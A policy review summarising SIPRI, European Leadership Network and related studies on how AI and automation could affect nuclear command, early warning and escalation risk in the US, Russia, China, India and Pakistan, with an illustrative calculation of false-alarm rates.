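John Borrie of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research looks for lessons in the cold war. In November 1979 someone mistakenly loaded an exercise tape into a computer at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), and the warning system showed a Soviet attack. Officers checked the radars separately and found no sign of one. In the early hours of 3 June 1980 a failed computer chip worth less than a dollar caused another false alarm. NORAD told President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way, and then that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was preparing to tell the President when a third call cancelled the alarm.

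Borrie compares a nuclear command system to a dumb-bell. One weight is the detection of an attack, the other is the machinery that carries out a launch order, and both are often highly automated. The bar between them is the part where people assess the evidence and decide. He fears that software will shorten the bar until nothing separates detection from launch. This could happen even if no government chose it, because officers might have no time to check a program's conclusion. In Borrie's view, the officers of 1980 already behaved somewhat like this, carrying out the steps of a response when they arguably should have seen that something was wrong.

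The picture improves on the phrase "human in the loop", which means that a person is present but doesn't specify what that person can check. It does not help predict which states will shorten the bar. Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania theorizes that the less a state trusts its second-strike capability, the more it will want to automate. He contrasts an American general who in 2016 wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber with a Russian general who in 2012 expected an unmanned nuclear bomber by the 2040s. Two officers' remarks are weak evidence, but the theory also fits the Soviet interest in automatic retaliation.

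Horowitz thinks the greatest danger may come from conventional war. If one side's machines fight faster than people can, a weaker nuclear power may fear that it will lose before it can react. It might then let junior commanders use nuclear weapons, adopt launch on warning, or strike first. He adds that the danger comes from speed, so hypersonic missiles could have the same effect even without autonomy.

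### How Perimeter was meant to work

The Soviet Union and the United States agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences, and the Soviet Union chose to defend only Moscow. To deter a first strike it therefore had to guarantee retaliation, even if the strike killed its leaders. In 1974 the government ordered work on Perimeter, which became operational in 1985. Topychkanov, in the Euro-Atlantic volume, describes the intended sequence:

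1. An operator alerts the system, or it alerts itself when sensors on land, at sea, in the air and in space confirm a nuclear attack.
2. It asks the General Staff for a yes or a no. If the supreme commander is alive and within reach, the General Staff passes on that person's decision.
3. If the General Staff is silent, the request goes to the Cheget, the "nuclear briefcase".
4. If nobody answers there, it goes to any command centre of the Strategic Rocket Forces.
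5. If every one of these is silent, Perimeter starts the retaliation.

Authorized commanders can see and cancel each change of status. Topychkanov finds it hard to imagine a false start, because the sensors must first confirm a nuclear attack.

Borrie gives a different account. He uses "Perimeter" for the rockets that broadcast the launch order and "Dead Hand" for the wider system. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and communication with the leadership had failed, the system would transfer launch authority to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They would decide whether to launch, though Borrie wonders how freely they would choose after repeated drills with a checklist.

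Contributors to SIPRI's volumes disagree about how automatic the system was. Li Xiang, a Chinese contributor to the second volume, writes that it would launch missiles automatically. Topychkanov insists that automation never replaced the human in the loop, yet the last step in the sequence he describes needs no human answer. He also reports that specialists disagree about how much of the system ever worked. According to a 2001 book edited by Podvig, only the command rockets did, while Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had served in the Rocket Forces and on the General Staff, said in 2009 that the whole system did. The firmest evidence for the Soviet period is Podvig's later research, which found that the automatic mode never ran.

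Russia took Perimeter out of service in 1995, but in 2011 the commander of its Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakayev, said it was operational again. No official has explained why Russia revived it, and outsiders do not know whether it now has an automatic mode.

Perimeter was partly stabilising, because Soviet leaders who trusted it to retaliate even if they died did not need to fire on an uncertain warning. But Soviet leaders kept it secret from the United States, so it could not make American planners more cautious.

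Topychkanov doubts that Perimeter still suits Russia. The Soviet Union had 39,197 warheads in 1985 and Russia about 6,850 in 2018, and he argues that too few would survive an American first strike for mass retaliation. He thought Russia might turn to plans for early, limited nuclear strikes, in which Perimeter would have little part. The smaller arsenal is weak evidence that too few warheads would survive, because even a surviving force as small as the one Soviet planners assumed would deter most governments. Topychkanov also calls launch on warning the main principle of Soviet planning until the end of the cold war, but Podvig's evidence contradicts this.

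### The Poseidon underwater drone

Poseidon is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered underwater vehicle that is launched from a submarine and can carry a nuclear warhead. Russian television revealed the project in 2015 as Status-6, and President Putin presented it in 2018. According to reports cited by Boulanin, it has a range of 10,000 kilometres, a top speed of 56 knots and a maximum depth of 1,000 metres. Underwater trials of its engine began in late 2018, and Russia planned to bring it into service by the end of 2027.

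Poseidon has to operate by itself because seawater blocks most radio signals, so nobody can steer it remotely from across an ocean. Its autonomy is therefore less a sign of advanced AI than it seems, and ballistic missiles also guide themselves after launch. But a missile arrives within half an hour, while Poseidon would need about four days at top speed to cover its full range, and Horowitz imagines it waiting off an enemy's coast indefinitely. A government could change its mind in that time, if it could still reach the vehicle. Topychkanov writes that crews should in theory supervise it through long trailing antennas, but he doubts that Russia could maintain the link in combat without revealing the vehicle's position.

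Russian specialists disagree about Poseidon's purpose. Topychkanov connects it with limited nuclear strikes, while Vasily Kashin of Moscow's Higher School of Economics sees it as a way to secure retaliation and offset American naval strength. Kashin's explanation is more convincing, since a weapon that spends days in transit is poorly suited to a sudden strike and an odd choice for a limited one. Hwang Il-Soon and Kim Ji-Sun, two South Korean contributors, point out that the explosion would destroy the vehicle's reactor along with the warhead and add to the radioactive contamination.

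### The attack China might not see

A warning system can report an attack that is not happening (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). Saalman argues that American analysts worry mostly about false positives, while Chinese analysts are much more concerned about false negatives. The Chinese analysts fear missing an attack by stealthy, fast and precise weapons, many of them conventional. They often write about Conventional Prompt Global Strike, an American programme to hit distant targets quickly without nuclear warheads. Saalman bases her chapter on a review of 904 Chinese-language articles, papers and books.

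Li argues that such an attack would matter so much because China has kept a fairly small force of mobile missiles, which deters the United States only while it is unsure of destroying them all. Chinese strategists call this "first-strike uncertainty". AI could reduce that uncertainty by learning from satellite images where launchers hide and how they move. Li cites a 2017 experiment at the University of Missouri in which a model found Chinese air-defence missile sites in 42 minutes with about 90 per cent accuracy. The same search would take a person nearly 60 hours. The model had trouble with camouflaged sites, and moving launchers would be harder still to find. If the United States did learn to find the missiles, Li expects that China would put its forces on higher alert, and that both sides would then be more inclined to strike first.

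Fear of missing an attack makes automation attractive. Stealthy weapons give faint signals, so engineers have to lower the threshold for raising an alarm, which produces more false alarms, or combine more sensors than people can watch. Fast weapons leave little time, so engineers also try to speed up the response, which leaves less time to catch false alarms. Saalman warns that China could produce false positives in trying to avoid false negatives.

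Saalman's evidence is suggestive but indirect. Technical papers show what engineers study and what the state will fund, but the armed forces may adopt only some of it. China's 2015 military strategy included a concept of "rapid response", which the 2019 version dropped, but Saalman still finds it in technical writing. She also reports that this literature hardly discusses keeping a human in the loop, but the example she cites is a paper on data links for drones, which would be unlikely to discuss nuclear command. Li writes in the same volume that people must keep ultimate control of nuclear weapons.

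Remarks at the Beijing workshop were more direct, though anonymous. One Chinese expert called the automation of nuclear response "a fact, rather than a guess". Another said that American advances might turn China's second strike into a "third strike", coming after successive attacks on its forces. In that case, the expert said, China would have to take countermeasures in advance.

A state that fears missing an attack can also make sure that enough of its weapons would survive one. Li recommends this to the weaker side, which could use AI to plan missile routes that avoid satellites, improve decoys and make submarines quieter. The false-negative argument is therefore strongest if China doubts that its missiles can stay hidden. If they can stay hidden, a missed warning would be a disaster but would not disarm the country.

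Other Chinese authors differ on how much AI matters. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that anxiety about a rival's technology can drive escalation by itself. Jiang Tianjiao of Shanghai International Studies University suspects that people have exaggerated AI's strategic role and doubts that AI can do much for deterrence, which depends on leaders who are often irrational.

### India and Pakistan

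In 1988, ten years before India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, India's representative told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that advanced electronics might lead to increasingly automated command systems. But in 2020, the contributors to Topychkanov's volume found India's military AI modest and Pakistan's even less visible. They blamed a lack of money and inefficient defence industries. Kritika Roy of the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses in New Delhi thought cautious procurement would keep machine learning out of India's weapons for some time.

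India and Pakistan share a border, so a missile could arrive in minutes, leaving little room for error. India has declared that it will not use nuclear weapons first, while Pakistan, which has weaker conventional forces, has made no such promise. Faster analysis of a warning could give leaders only a little more time, so it is still tempting to delegate authority or prepare responses in advance.

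The rivalry is also lopsided, because Pakistan directs its nuclear forces at India, while India has to deter China as well. Indian authors object to the term "South Asia" in nuclear debates because it leaves China out. AI that India acquires to watch Chinese forces could presumably watch Pakistani launchers too, and Pakistan would have no way to rule this out. Saima Aman Sial of the Center for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad accepts that better warning could make the region more stable, but worries about the effects of combining AI with pre-emptive doctrines.

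Maaike Verbruggen, who co-wrote SIPRI's 2017 survey, describes a danger that does not require an advanced arsenal. Someone could use AI to forge satellite images of moving missile launchers, and networks of fake accounts could then spread public demands for retaliation. Most contributors did not expect AI to cause a nuclear war in the region in the foreseeable future, but most wanted governments to act early. Malinda Meegoda, a Sri Lankan researcher, proposed centres for reducing nuclear risk and an agreement on incidents at sea, while others preferred a binding treaty.

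South Asia is hard to reconcile with Horowitz's theory. Pakistan has as much reason as any state to worry about its retaliatory force, yet SIPRI's South Asia volume reports little sign of automation there. Insecurity may explain why a government wants automation, but the government also needs money, engineers and data to build it.

### Shared fears and local ones

| State | Main fear in the volumes | Expected use of AI and automation in nuclear forces |
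|---|---|---|
| United States | Software that fails in unforeseen situations | Support for warning and guidance, with people deciding |
| Russia | A disarming first strike, with missile defences stopping what survives | Backup command (Perimeter) and unmanned delivery (Poseidon) |
| China | A precise strike that its sensors miss | Faster warning and response |
| India | Threats from both China and Pakistan | Little in the near term |
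| Pakistan | Losing the ability to retaliate against India | Little visible so far |

Authors in all three regions feared that AI would make hidden weapons easier to find, and all thought conventional military uses of AI could add to nuclear risk. Participants from several countries also raised concerns about automation bias. The regions' concerns differed mostly because of how much of its nuclear force each state can lose and still deter an attack. Russia and the United States have so many warheads that surveillance would have to improve enormously before it threatened them all. China has fewer, and its submarines are noisy and leave port through the shallow South China Sea, so smaller advances alarm it.

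AI could also affect the security of states without nuclear weapons. Arie Koichi, a Japanese officer and researcher, worries that it could weaken the American promise to defend Japan and South Korea with nuclear weapons, and wants both countries to be included in any consultations.

The Euro-Atlantic authors broadly agreed that AI worsens existing risks more than it creates new ones, and several concluded that familiar remedies would help, such as lower alert levels and promises not to use nuclear weapons first. They are right, but this is not very reassuring, because states have known of these remedies for decades and those that most fear a disarming strike are the least likely to lower their alert levels.

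### What later events have borne out

The expectation that militaries would adopt AI in their conventional forces first has held up best. Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, finds that AI does not yet run nuclear launch systems in the region, but that India and Pakistan, which fought each other in May 2025, are rapidly adding it to their conventional forces. Khan's concerns about shorter decision times and false impressions of advantage are similar to those of Horowitz and Rickli. Sethi (2026) still considers AI's threat to the survival of retaliatory forces one of the main worries.

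Conventional threats have also entered nuclear planning, as the Chinese and Russian authors suggested they would. Su and colleagues report that nuclear-armed states have begun to account for advanced conventional weapons, and for states without nuclear weapons, in their doctrines. The predicted shift to launch on warning is less certain. In 2025 Su and colleagues still described it as a change that AI may prompt a state to make, much as Horowitz had in 2019.

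Some workshop participants saw a brief opportunity to return to arms control before the technology matured. Governments did not take it, and even New START has since lapsed.

The volumes' account of the technology is their most outdated part. Frank Sauer of Bundeswehr University Munich wrote in 2019 that machine learning could handle only extremely narrow tasks, and Horowitz limited his chapter to software built for a single purpose. Current language models are far more general. They can help with deliberation, which is in the middle of Borrie's dumb-bell, the part he believed only people still did.

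## SIPRI's 2020 report on how AI affects nuclear risk

SIPRI's regional volumes contained dozens of expert opinions but no single shared view. In June 2020 Vincent Boulanin, Lora Saalman, Petr Topychkanov, Fei Su and Moa Peldán Carlsson concluded the project with a joint report examining what AI could add to nuclear forces and how that could lead to nuclear war. They drew on the earlier workshops, another in New York, and official documents and expert writing from eight nuclear-armed states. They left out Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons.

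The team worried most that governments afraid of falling behind might put AI into nuclear forces, or into systems connected with them, before anyone could show that it was safe.

### Possible uses and how ready they were

| Area | Possible uses | State of development in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning and surveillance | Recognising objects and troop movements, searching intelligence for signs of an attack, long patrols by drones | Project Maven (analysis of drone video) in research; Orca underwater drone in production |
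| Command and control | Comparing courses of action, protecting networks, relaying messages by drone if satellites fail | Rule-based automation widespread; Deep Green, an American planning aid, in research |
| Delivery | Steering hypersonic missiles, uncrewed bombers and underwater vehicles | Ballistic missiles already self-guided; machine learning in American hypersonic weapons possible but unconfirmed |
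| Non-nuclear operations | Missile defence, cyberattack, jamming, forged recordings, robot guards | Aegis missile defence in service; Russian guard robots already accompanying mobile missiles; automatic repair of software flaws in research |

The AI that the American armed forces were already using was rule-based. They had approved the purchase of only two of the newer autonomous systems the team surveyed, the Orca and the MQ-25 Stingray naval drone. The rest were still experimental, and the Pentagon had not yet determined whether they were safe and reliable or whether the services would accept them.

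SIPRI's team thought early warning was the most promising area for AI, because software that sorts sensor data faster could give leaders more time to decide. The team was much less confident about software that predicts an attack before it starts. A Russian workshop participant noted that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so developers would have to train such a program on wargames, which contain their designers' assumptions about the enemy. Participants doubted that any government would strike first based on such a prediction alone.

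The team maintained Boulanin's 2019 forecast of little change in command and control in the near term. Nuclear forces are slow to replace their equipment. In 2016 the United States still coordinated nuclear operations with 8-inch floppy disks, which it reportedly replaced only in 2019. The team found one exception to the expert consensus against automating the launch decision. In August 2019 two American specialists publicly called for a fully automated command system based on machine learning.

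The team attributes most of the benefit of using uncrewed vehicles for nuclear delivery to their physical properties, and less to their software. One of these properties is endurance. In 2018 a solar-powered drone flew for 26 days, a record for an uncrewed aircraft. A government can also recall a drone or a bomber, but not a ballistic missile. Being able to recall a weapon could give leaders more time in a crisis, provided that the radio link survives.

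Machine learning had its widest range of uses outside nuclear forces. Air defence software could learn to tell an airliner from a strategic bomber by training on examples, some of them artificial, instead of relying on a library of stored signatures. In cyber operations, the same methods can find software flaws for a defender to repair or an attacker to exploit. American officials were interested in "left-of-launch" operations, which disable a missile before it takes off, for instance by a cyberattack on its command system. A state that feared such an attack could doubt its ability to retaliate even if its rival's nuclear forces used no AI.

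### Uses that could make war less likely

The team accepts that AI could also strengthen stability. Better warning systems would help leaders judge ambiguous reports. Software could protect command networks from intruders and predict component failures. New delivery systems could be harder to destroy, which would make a state more confident that it could retaliate. Leaders could rehearse crises in more realistic simulations. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had already built an online game, SIGNAL, to study how different weapons affect players' behaviour as a conflict escalates.

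The fifth use is checking that states keep their arms control commitments. Image recognition would let more governments and private groups search satellite images for prohibited activity, and the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban was working on machine learning for seismic data. But an accused state could reasonably ask how the model had reached its conclusion, and the inspectors might be unable to explain.

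The team lists hypersonic missiles among both the stabilising uses of AI, because they help a state to retaliate, and the destabilising ones, because they could destroy a rival's nuclear forces. It argues that the effect depends on the balance between the two states. Where forces are roughly equal, AI may confirm that neither side can win. Where they are unequal, it may widen the gap, or narrow it if the weaker side makes better use of the technology. This is reasonable, but it fits almost any outcome, so it is little help in predicting one.

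### From rivalry to escalation

The argument about premature adoption begins with competition between states. Between 2017 and early 2018, at least 17 countries published a national strategy or made a major policy announcement on AI. The team calls this a "capability race" rather than an "arms race" because states were competing for engineers, data and computing power, and civilian companies were mostly in the lead.

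A government that believes it is losing may lower its standards of safety and reliability to field a system sooner. The team thinks states that are technologically behind are the most tempted to do this. Engineers have no dependable way to test a learned model, so they can't tell the government how much risk it is taking.

A system fielded in this way may fail, or its operators may misuse it. They may trust it too much, or too little, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did when they ignored correct data. They may also be "out of the loop", meaning that after watching the system work by itself, they cannot grasp the situation quickly enough when it goes wrong. The team blames this last problem for two incidents in the 2003 invasion of Iraq in which American Patriot air defence batteries fired on their own side.

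In the last step, failure leads to escalation, and this depends on speed. Commanders adopt AI to gain time, but if both sides adopt it, events move faster and everyone has less time than before. This adds pressure to automate more and leaves fewer chances to catch mistakes. SIPRI (2025) repeated the warning that faster reactions may increase the risk of miscalculation.

Workshop participants discussed how accidental escalation might begin with a modern version of the Petrov incident, in which a warning system based on machine learning reports an attack that is not happening. Some thought officers would be less inclined to check a system known to be better than the old one. A Russian expert replied that such false alarms "happen all the time", and that states with weapons on alert require several systems to agree. Others doubted that every state had the money or the will for such precautions.

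One participant described a scenario of inadvertent escalation in which an unknown object appears near the Russian naval base at Murmansk. Russia mistakes it for a submarine or an autonomous torpedo and puts its forces on high alert. The United States detects this and does the same. The object is a surveillance drone belonging to a non-nuclear American ally, which has lost control of it and has not told Washington. In this scenario, no warning software fails and no nuclear force contains any new AI.

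The claim that rivalry leads states to lower their safety standards is the least supported part of the argument. The team gives no case of a state relaxing its safety rules for nuclear systems to keep up in AI, and it expects adoption in nuclear forces to be "slow and steady", which is hard to reconcile with a rush. It most often suspects North Korea of haste, but it also writes that North Korea, India and Pakistan reportedly had no early-warning systems and no operationally deployed nuclear weapons. The states most likely to hurry therefore had the fewest systems through which a false alarm could do harm.

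The argument is more convincing for surveillance drones, intelligence software and conventional weapons. Armed forces replace these faster and test them less strictly than nuclear command systems, and a mistake in one can still reach the people who decide on nuclear use. Even then, other things have to go wrong. In SIPRI's *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, the press release for the report, Saalman considers AI unlikely to be the trigger for nuclear use and also points to regional tensions and misread signals.

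### The effect of merely believing a rival is ahead

The team builds on Jean-Marc Rickli's point that a mistaken belief can damage stability, and lists what a government might do if it feared a rival's technology. It could join the race for AI, build more or different nuclear weapons, abandon a promise not to use them first, put them on higher alert, or automate retaliation. It might do any of these years before the technology worked, or even if the technology never worked.

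States have changed their forces out of concern about what other states' missile defences might one day achieve. The evidence that AI has had the same effect is weaker. In 2014 the United States announced its Third Offset Strategy, a plan to keep its military lead through new technology. The report cites Vasily Kashin and Michael Raska's claim that Russia intended to respond with a wider range of nuclear weapons. But Russia had other reasons to want these weapons, including American missile defences, and nobody can say how much of its response was due to AI.

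Workshop participants doubted that worry about AI would by itself lead a state to raise its alert level. The team thought no major nuclear power was likely to automate its launch decision, though it noted that no agreement forbade this. The claim about belief is therefore plausible as an account of how AI could worsen an already bad rivalry.

### An illustration: why most alarms would still be false

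The following figures are illustrative and do not come from SIPRI. Suppose a warning network records 10,000 events a year that might be a missile launch, such as space launches, fires and reflected sunlight. Its software wrongly reports an attack in 0.1 per cent of harmless cases and detects 99 per cent of real attacks. The chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 10,000.

The network then produces 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 false alarms a year. It produces 0.0001 × 0.99 = 0.000099 true alarms a year, or roughly one every 10,000 years. The chance that a given alarm is real is 0.000099 divided by the total of about 10, or about 1 in 100,000.

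| Warning system | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Original software | 10 a year | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Software with a tenth of the false-positive rate | 1 a year | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Two independent systems that must agree, each as good as the original | 1 a century | About 1 in 100 |

Software that is ten times better would reduce the number of dangerous moments from ten a year to one, though an officer who believed its alarms would still be wrong 9,999 times out of 10,000. But if officers trusted the new software so much that they became more than ten times as likely to accept a false alarm, this automation bias would outweigh the improvement and the total risk would go up.

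Adding a second system helps far more, provided that its errors are independent of the first's. If the second system also misclassified one in ten of the events that the first misclassified, there would again be one false alarm a year, and the chance that an alarm was real would fall back to about 1 in 10,000. Two models trained on the same data could easily share errors in this way.

The real chance of an attack is unknown and changes with events. If a severe crisis raised it to 1 in 100 for the year, about 999 in 1,000 alarms from the original software would still be false. Besides the alarm itself, officers can also consider how many missiles the system reports and whether an attack makes political sense, as Petrov did.

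### The recommendations

The team recommends that warning networks combine different kinds of sensor with different algorithms. Where two machine-learning models do the same job, developers should train them on different data. Trained analysts should check the result, and no government should decide on a launch from a single source. The team also wants people to be the only link between warning and launch systems, and wants machine learning kept out of the most critical parts of nuclear command until engineers can test it reliably. A state could take all these steps alone, without trusting a rival, and they would be worth taking even if the team's forecasts turned out to be wrong.

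The political proposals depend more on goodwill. The team would like all nuclear-armed states to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and Russia and the United States to take their missiles off high alert, but admits that neither is likely. Some Russian and American participants did not agree that a universal no-first-use promise would even be desirable.

More modestly, the report asks states to publish their military AI policies, name an official whom other governments can contact, give notice of exercises that might look threatening, and do joint research on testing. This openness is meant to correct false beliefs about a rival's AI. But a state may exaggerate or play down its progress, as the team warns, and outsiders cannot easily check. Even an honest statement will calm a rival only if the truth is less alarming than what the rival had imagined. News that a navy had learned to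 track submarines, for example, would alarm the rival further.

The team suggests that states might agree to ban fully automated nuclear command, the one use of AI that made every workshop participant uncomfortable. Inspectors would have to read the software to verify such a ban, and no nuclear-armed state is likely to let them. The team therefore thinks a treaty might have to do without verification, as the 1972 ban on biological weapons does. The UN body it recommends is the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and can set up groups of technical experts. Several years later, SIPRI found no framework devoted solely to AI in nuclear forces, and Su and colleagues returned to the problem in 2025.

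### Thin evidence and the 2024 revision

The team acknowledges that its forecasts are speculative because nuclear-armed states say little about their plans. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of American nuclear policy, mentioned autonomous systems only in a brief reference to Russia's Poseidon. The team found no official Russian account of how AI would serve nuclear deterrence, so it relied partly on what Russian diplomats had said in Geneva about conventional autonomous weapons. Those statements are weak evidence of what software Russia is building for its nuclear weapons.

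In 2020 the SIPRI team expected the latest advances in AI to take "many years, if not decades" to become military capabilities, but it happened faster. Vladislav Chernavskikh's background paper for SIPRI, published in September 2024, reports that armed forces were by then using machine learning in Gaza and Ukraine, and that the US Navy had acquired a system for detecting underwater threats that took one year to develop from commercial technology.

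The 2020 report also covers only AI built for particular tasks. Chernavskikh had to add foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that include language models. The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima in 2023 to study their military uses. China was reportedly using Baidu's Ernie Bot, a language model similar to ChatGPT, in combat simulations, and a French state research body was working with the arms company Thales on models for intelligence and command. Chernavskikh did not consider any of these a fully operational capability.

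Chernavskikh, however, is less certain than the 2020 team that nuclear forces will adopt AI. The team had no doubt that machine learning would enter nuclear weapon systems, and thought the open questions were when, how and through whom. Chernavskikh writes that the military use of advanced AI "should not be seen as inevitable" and gives several reasons why nuclear forces in particular might do without it.

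Some of these reasons concern the models. They can produce false statements that sound confident, and in 2024 the methods for making them easier to understand also made them perform worse. Training a model to resist hostile inputs could also make it worse at detecting new threats. Other reasons concern nuclear weapons. There have been few nuclear crises to learn from, and much of the existing data is classified. If only a handful of people are allowed to see a model's training data, even fewer can explain its mistakes. Governments also keep their nuclear threats vague on purpose, which makes it hard for software to infer a rival's intentions. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and better ones may remove the first group of obstacles, but there will still be few past nuclear crises to learn from.

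Chernavskikh also expects limited access to hardware to hold some states back. The United States and its allies accounted for 92 per cent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain, and sanctions had forced Russia to scale back its plans for AI. A shortage would matter most to a state that wants to build a foundation model from scratch, since the models that armed forces already use need much less computing power.

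The paper is also relevant to the argument about haste. Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defence secretary, said in 2023 that most commercial systems based on language models were not yet mature enough to meet the Pentagon's principles. Researchers at Russia's defence ministry saw the opacity of current models as a major constraint on using them in the Strategic Rocket Forces, and Chinese experts described untrustworthy AI as an obstacle for their military. Specialists in all three countries thus knew the dangers of adopting AI too early, but their governments might not listen to them in a crisis or under pressure from a rival's success.

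Some uses of AI also don't need a decision by the people in charge of nuclear forces. Rhombus Power, an American company, claims to have alerted US government customers to imminent North Korean missile launches. The company has a product to sell, but its claim illustrates a likely way for AI to influence nuclear decisions. A prediction from commercial software can reach a national leader in an ordinary intelligence briefing, even if the warning system itself contains no machine learning.

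## The European Leadership Network's study of AI in nuclear command, 2023

SIPRI's 2020 report dealt with software built for single tasks. By 2023 ChatGPT was in wide use, and armed forces were debating what language models could do for them. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, compared how China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States viewed the use of the newer technology in nuclear command. These are the P5, the five states that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear weapon states.

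All five were interested in using AI for warning, intelligence and planning, and none said publicly that a machine should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Saltini proposed a moratorium on using the riskiest models in the most sensitive parts of nuclear command.

### Four bibliographies and two workshops

The ELN commissioned four annotated bibliographies from non-governmental experts, who surveyed what officials, officers and academics had written in China, France, Russia and Britain. They presented their findings at a first workshop. At a second, experts from all five states, including scholars, defence practitioners and people from private companies, worked on recommendations and took part in two tabletop exercises. The discussions were confidential, and Saltini does not say how many people attended.

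The study compares five states. Nobody wrote a bibliography for the United States, so Saltini covered it from her own reading of public documents. This probably explains why *Artificial Intelligence and NC3* (2024), the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's (VCDNP) summary of a panel it held on the study, mentions only four states. The panel covered the countries that had bibliographies.

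The US State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance paid for the project, so one of the five governments under study was also the sponsor.

### The United States, Britain and France

| State | Uses of AI that officials discussed | Uses that independent experts discussed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Warning and attack assessment, decision support, targeting, protecting communications | Much the same, plus faster transmission of orders |
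| United Kingdom | Combining data, planning, detecting targets | Detecting threats, predicting an enemy's moves and suggesting responses |
| France | Processing information, early warning, comparing courses of action | Detecting threats, more precise strikes |
| China | Command and decision-making, missile guidance | Warning, intelligence, support for nuclear command, targeting |
| Russia | None cited | Radar processing, guarding missile sites, planning retaliation, transmitting orders |

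The table condenses Saltini's longer table of interest in AI for nuclear command, but many of the official documents she used concern military AI in general. She writes that British official sources hardly connect AI with nuclear weapons and that French ones noticeably omit the subject. Official French interest in AI for early warning therefore doesn't show that France plans to use AI in its nuclear forces.

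American documents were the most explicit about nuclear command. The United States wanted AI to give leaders more time and speed up the transmission of orders, and it insisted on a human in the loop for critical decisions. Saltini also found that the United States was interested in improving counterforce with software that identifies and tracks targets. A promise of human approval would do little to reassure a rival worried about this software, because a person could still order a strike on the missiles the software had found.

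Britain had committed to keeping human political control of its nuclear weapons, and Saltini said in Vienna that the country had ruled out fully autonomous decision-making. Its officials were more worried about adversaries who might use AI unethically. Saltini expects that Britain could use AI to protect its links with the missile submarine it always keeps on patrol, though she infers this from Britain's nuclear posture and does not cite a British plan.

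French officials thought the technology too immature to discuss seriously in nuclear doctrine. French debate on deterrence is also traditionally conservative, and even raising the subject can look like a departure from settled policy. Héloïse Fayet of the French Institute of International Relations told the Vienna audience that French think tanks agreed France should not put AI into its nuclear command. They were concerned about what other states would do, especially if AI made French forces easier to find or affected launch on warning. French plans for military AI also cover how the armed forces would keep operating without it in an extreme situation. That precaution makes sense for nuclear command too, because commanders can safely switch the software off only if they still know how to work without it.

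### What Chinese authors wanted, and whom they were describing

SIPRI researchers Su and Yuan (2023) wrote the Chinese bibliography, *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*. It quotes dozens of passages from Chinese articles, some by officers of the People's Liberation Army. One article lists three ways to combine AI with nuclear weapons: analysing intelligence to recognise an attack or predict where an enemy will deploy its weapons, improving the command system, and building launchers that can act with more autonomy. Its authors thought such launchers were technically achievable, but saw obstacles in reliability, legal and moral objections, and whether the military would trust the machines.

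Other Chinese authors wanted the nuclear powers to ban AI from nuclear command altogether and to keep nuclear weapons off AI-enabled unmanned vehicles. Most of the writers Su and Yuan read took a middle position. They accepted AI as an assistant but wanted people to make the final decision, even if the technology advanced quickly.

China's 2021 position paper on military AI required that people control weapon systems and be able to suspend them at any time, but did not say whether this covered nuclear command. Su and Yuan think that the Communist Party's insistence on complete control of the army could reduce some of the risk. That tradition does make the party unlikely to let a machine decide whether to launch, but it would not protect party leaders from a false warning.

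Chinese authors also disagreed about how much AI threatens China's ability to retaliate. The pessimists argued that a rival would only have to make retaliation look less certain to push leaders to strike first or build more dangerous weapons, even if it could not destroy China's missiles. The sceptics replied that AI could not fundamentally change whether a major power's missiles survive an attack and get through enemy defences, so it would mainly affect conventional war. China's rapid nuclear build-up suggests that its planners do not take the survival of their missiles for granted, but they may have other reasons to want more weapons.

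Su and Yuan note that Chinese discussions of AI in nuclear command focus on competitors, especially the United States. Two army analysts took their list of nuclear uses for AI from a 2019 article by James Johnson in an English-language journal, the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. A Chinese article on AI-enabled early warning may therefore be summarising Western theory or American plans rather than describing a Chinese programme.

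The two papers also don't clearly separate the views of Chinese experts from the position of the state. Saltini writes that China says nuclear powers should not use AI-enabled systems to strike each other's strategic assets. Su and Yuan also attribute the idea to China, but the passages they quote come from authors advising the government on what it could propose, so they are weak evidence of a Chinese negotiating position.

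The Chinese authors acknowledged that Chinese officers had too little data to train models for command decisions, and that little of it was labelled with the right answer. One proposal was to collect large amounts of data from online war games, but this data would show how people play when nothing is at stake.

### Two Russian debates

Oleg Shakirov, a Russian researcher at Johns Hopkins University, wrote the European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023). He found two groups of authors who rarely engaged with each other. Officers and engineers wrote in military journals about maintenance, early warning and command, while specialists in international relations wrote about stability and arms control. As a result, the people who understand the software may not think about how a rival would react to it.

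Many of the military authors were interested in using AI for modest tasks. *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* describes a model that evaluates diagnostic data on the equipment of Russia's missile forces. It also describes radars and command posts detecting a missile launch, with staff analysing the missile's flight before making the final judgement that the launch is real. Russian authors generally defended this division of labour.

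Saltini also reports that some analysts wanted AI throughout the command structure instead of in isolated tasks, and that some of the literature mentions its use in planning retaliation and in semi-automatic transmission of launch orders. She found general agreement that people should remain central to any decision on nuclear use, but less public information about human control in Russia than in any other P5 state. In a separate assessment, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) considers it likely that Russia will apply AI to the command and management of its nuclear forces.

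Shakirov suggests that states discuss whether a rule could put AI in nuclear forces off limits to cyberattack. This proposal, Shakirov's most distinctive, draws on cold war arms control. Moscow and Washington have long agreed not to interfere with the satellites and other technical means they use to check each other's compliance. A similar rule for AI would also protect the attacker, since a state that corrupts its rival's warning software may cause the false alarm it most fears. But spies and saboteurs often break into a network in the same way, so the victim might not be able to tell whether an intruder meant to spy or do damage.

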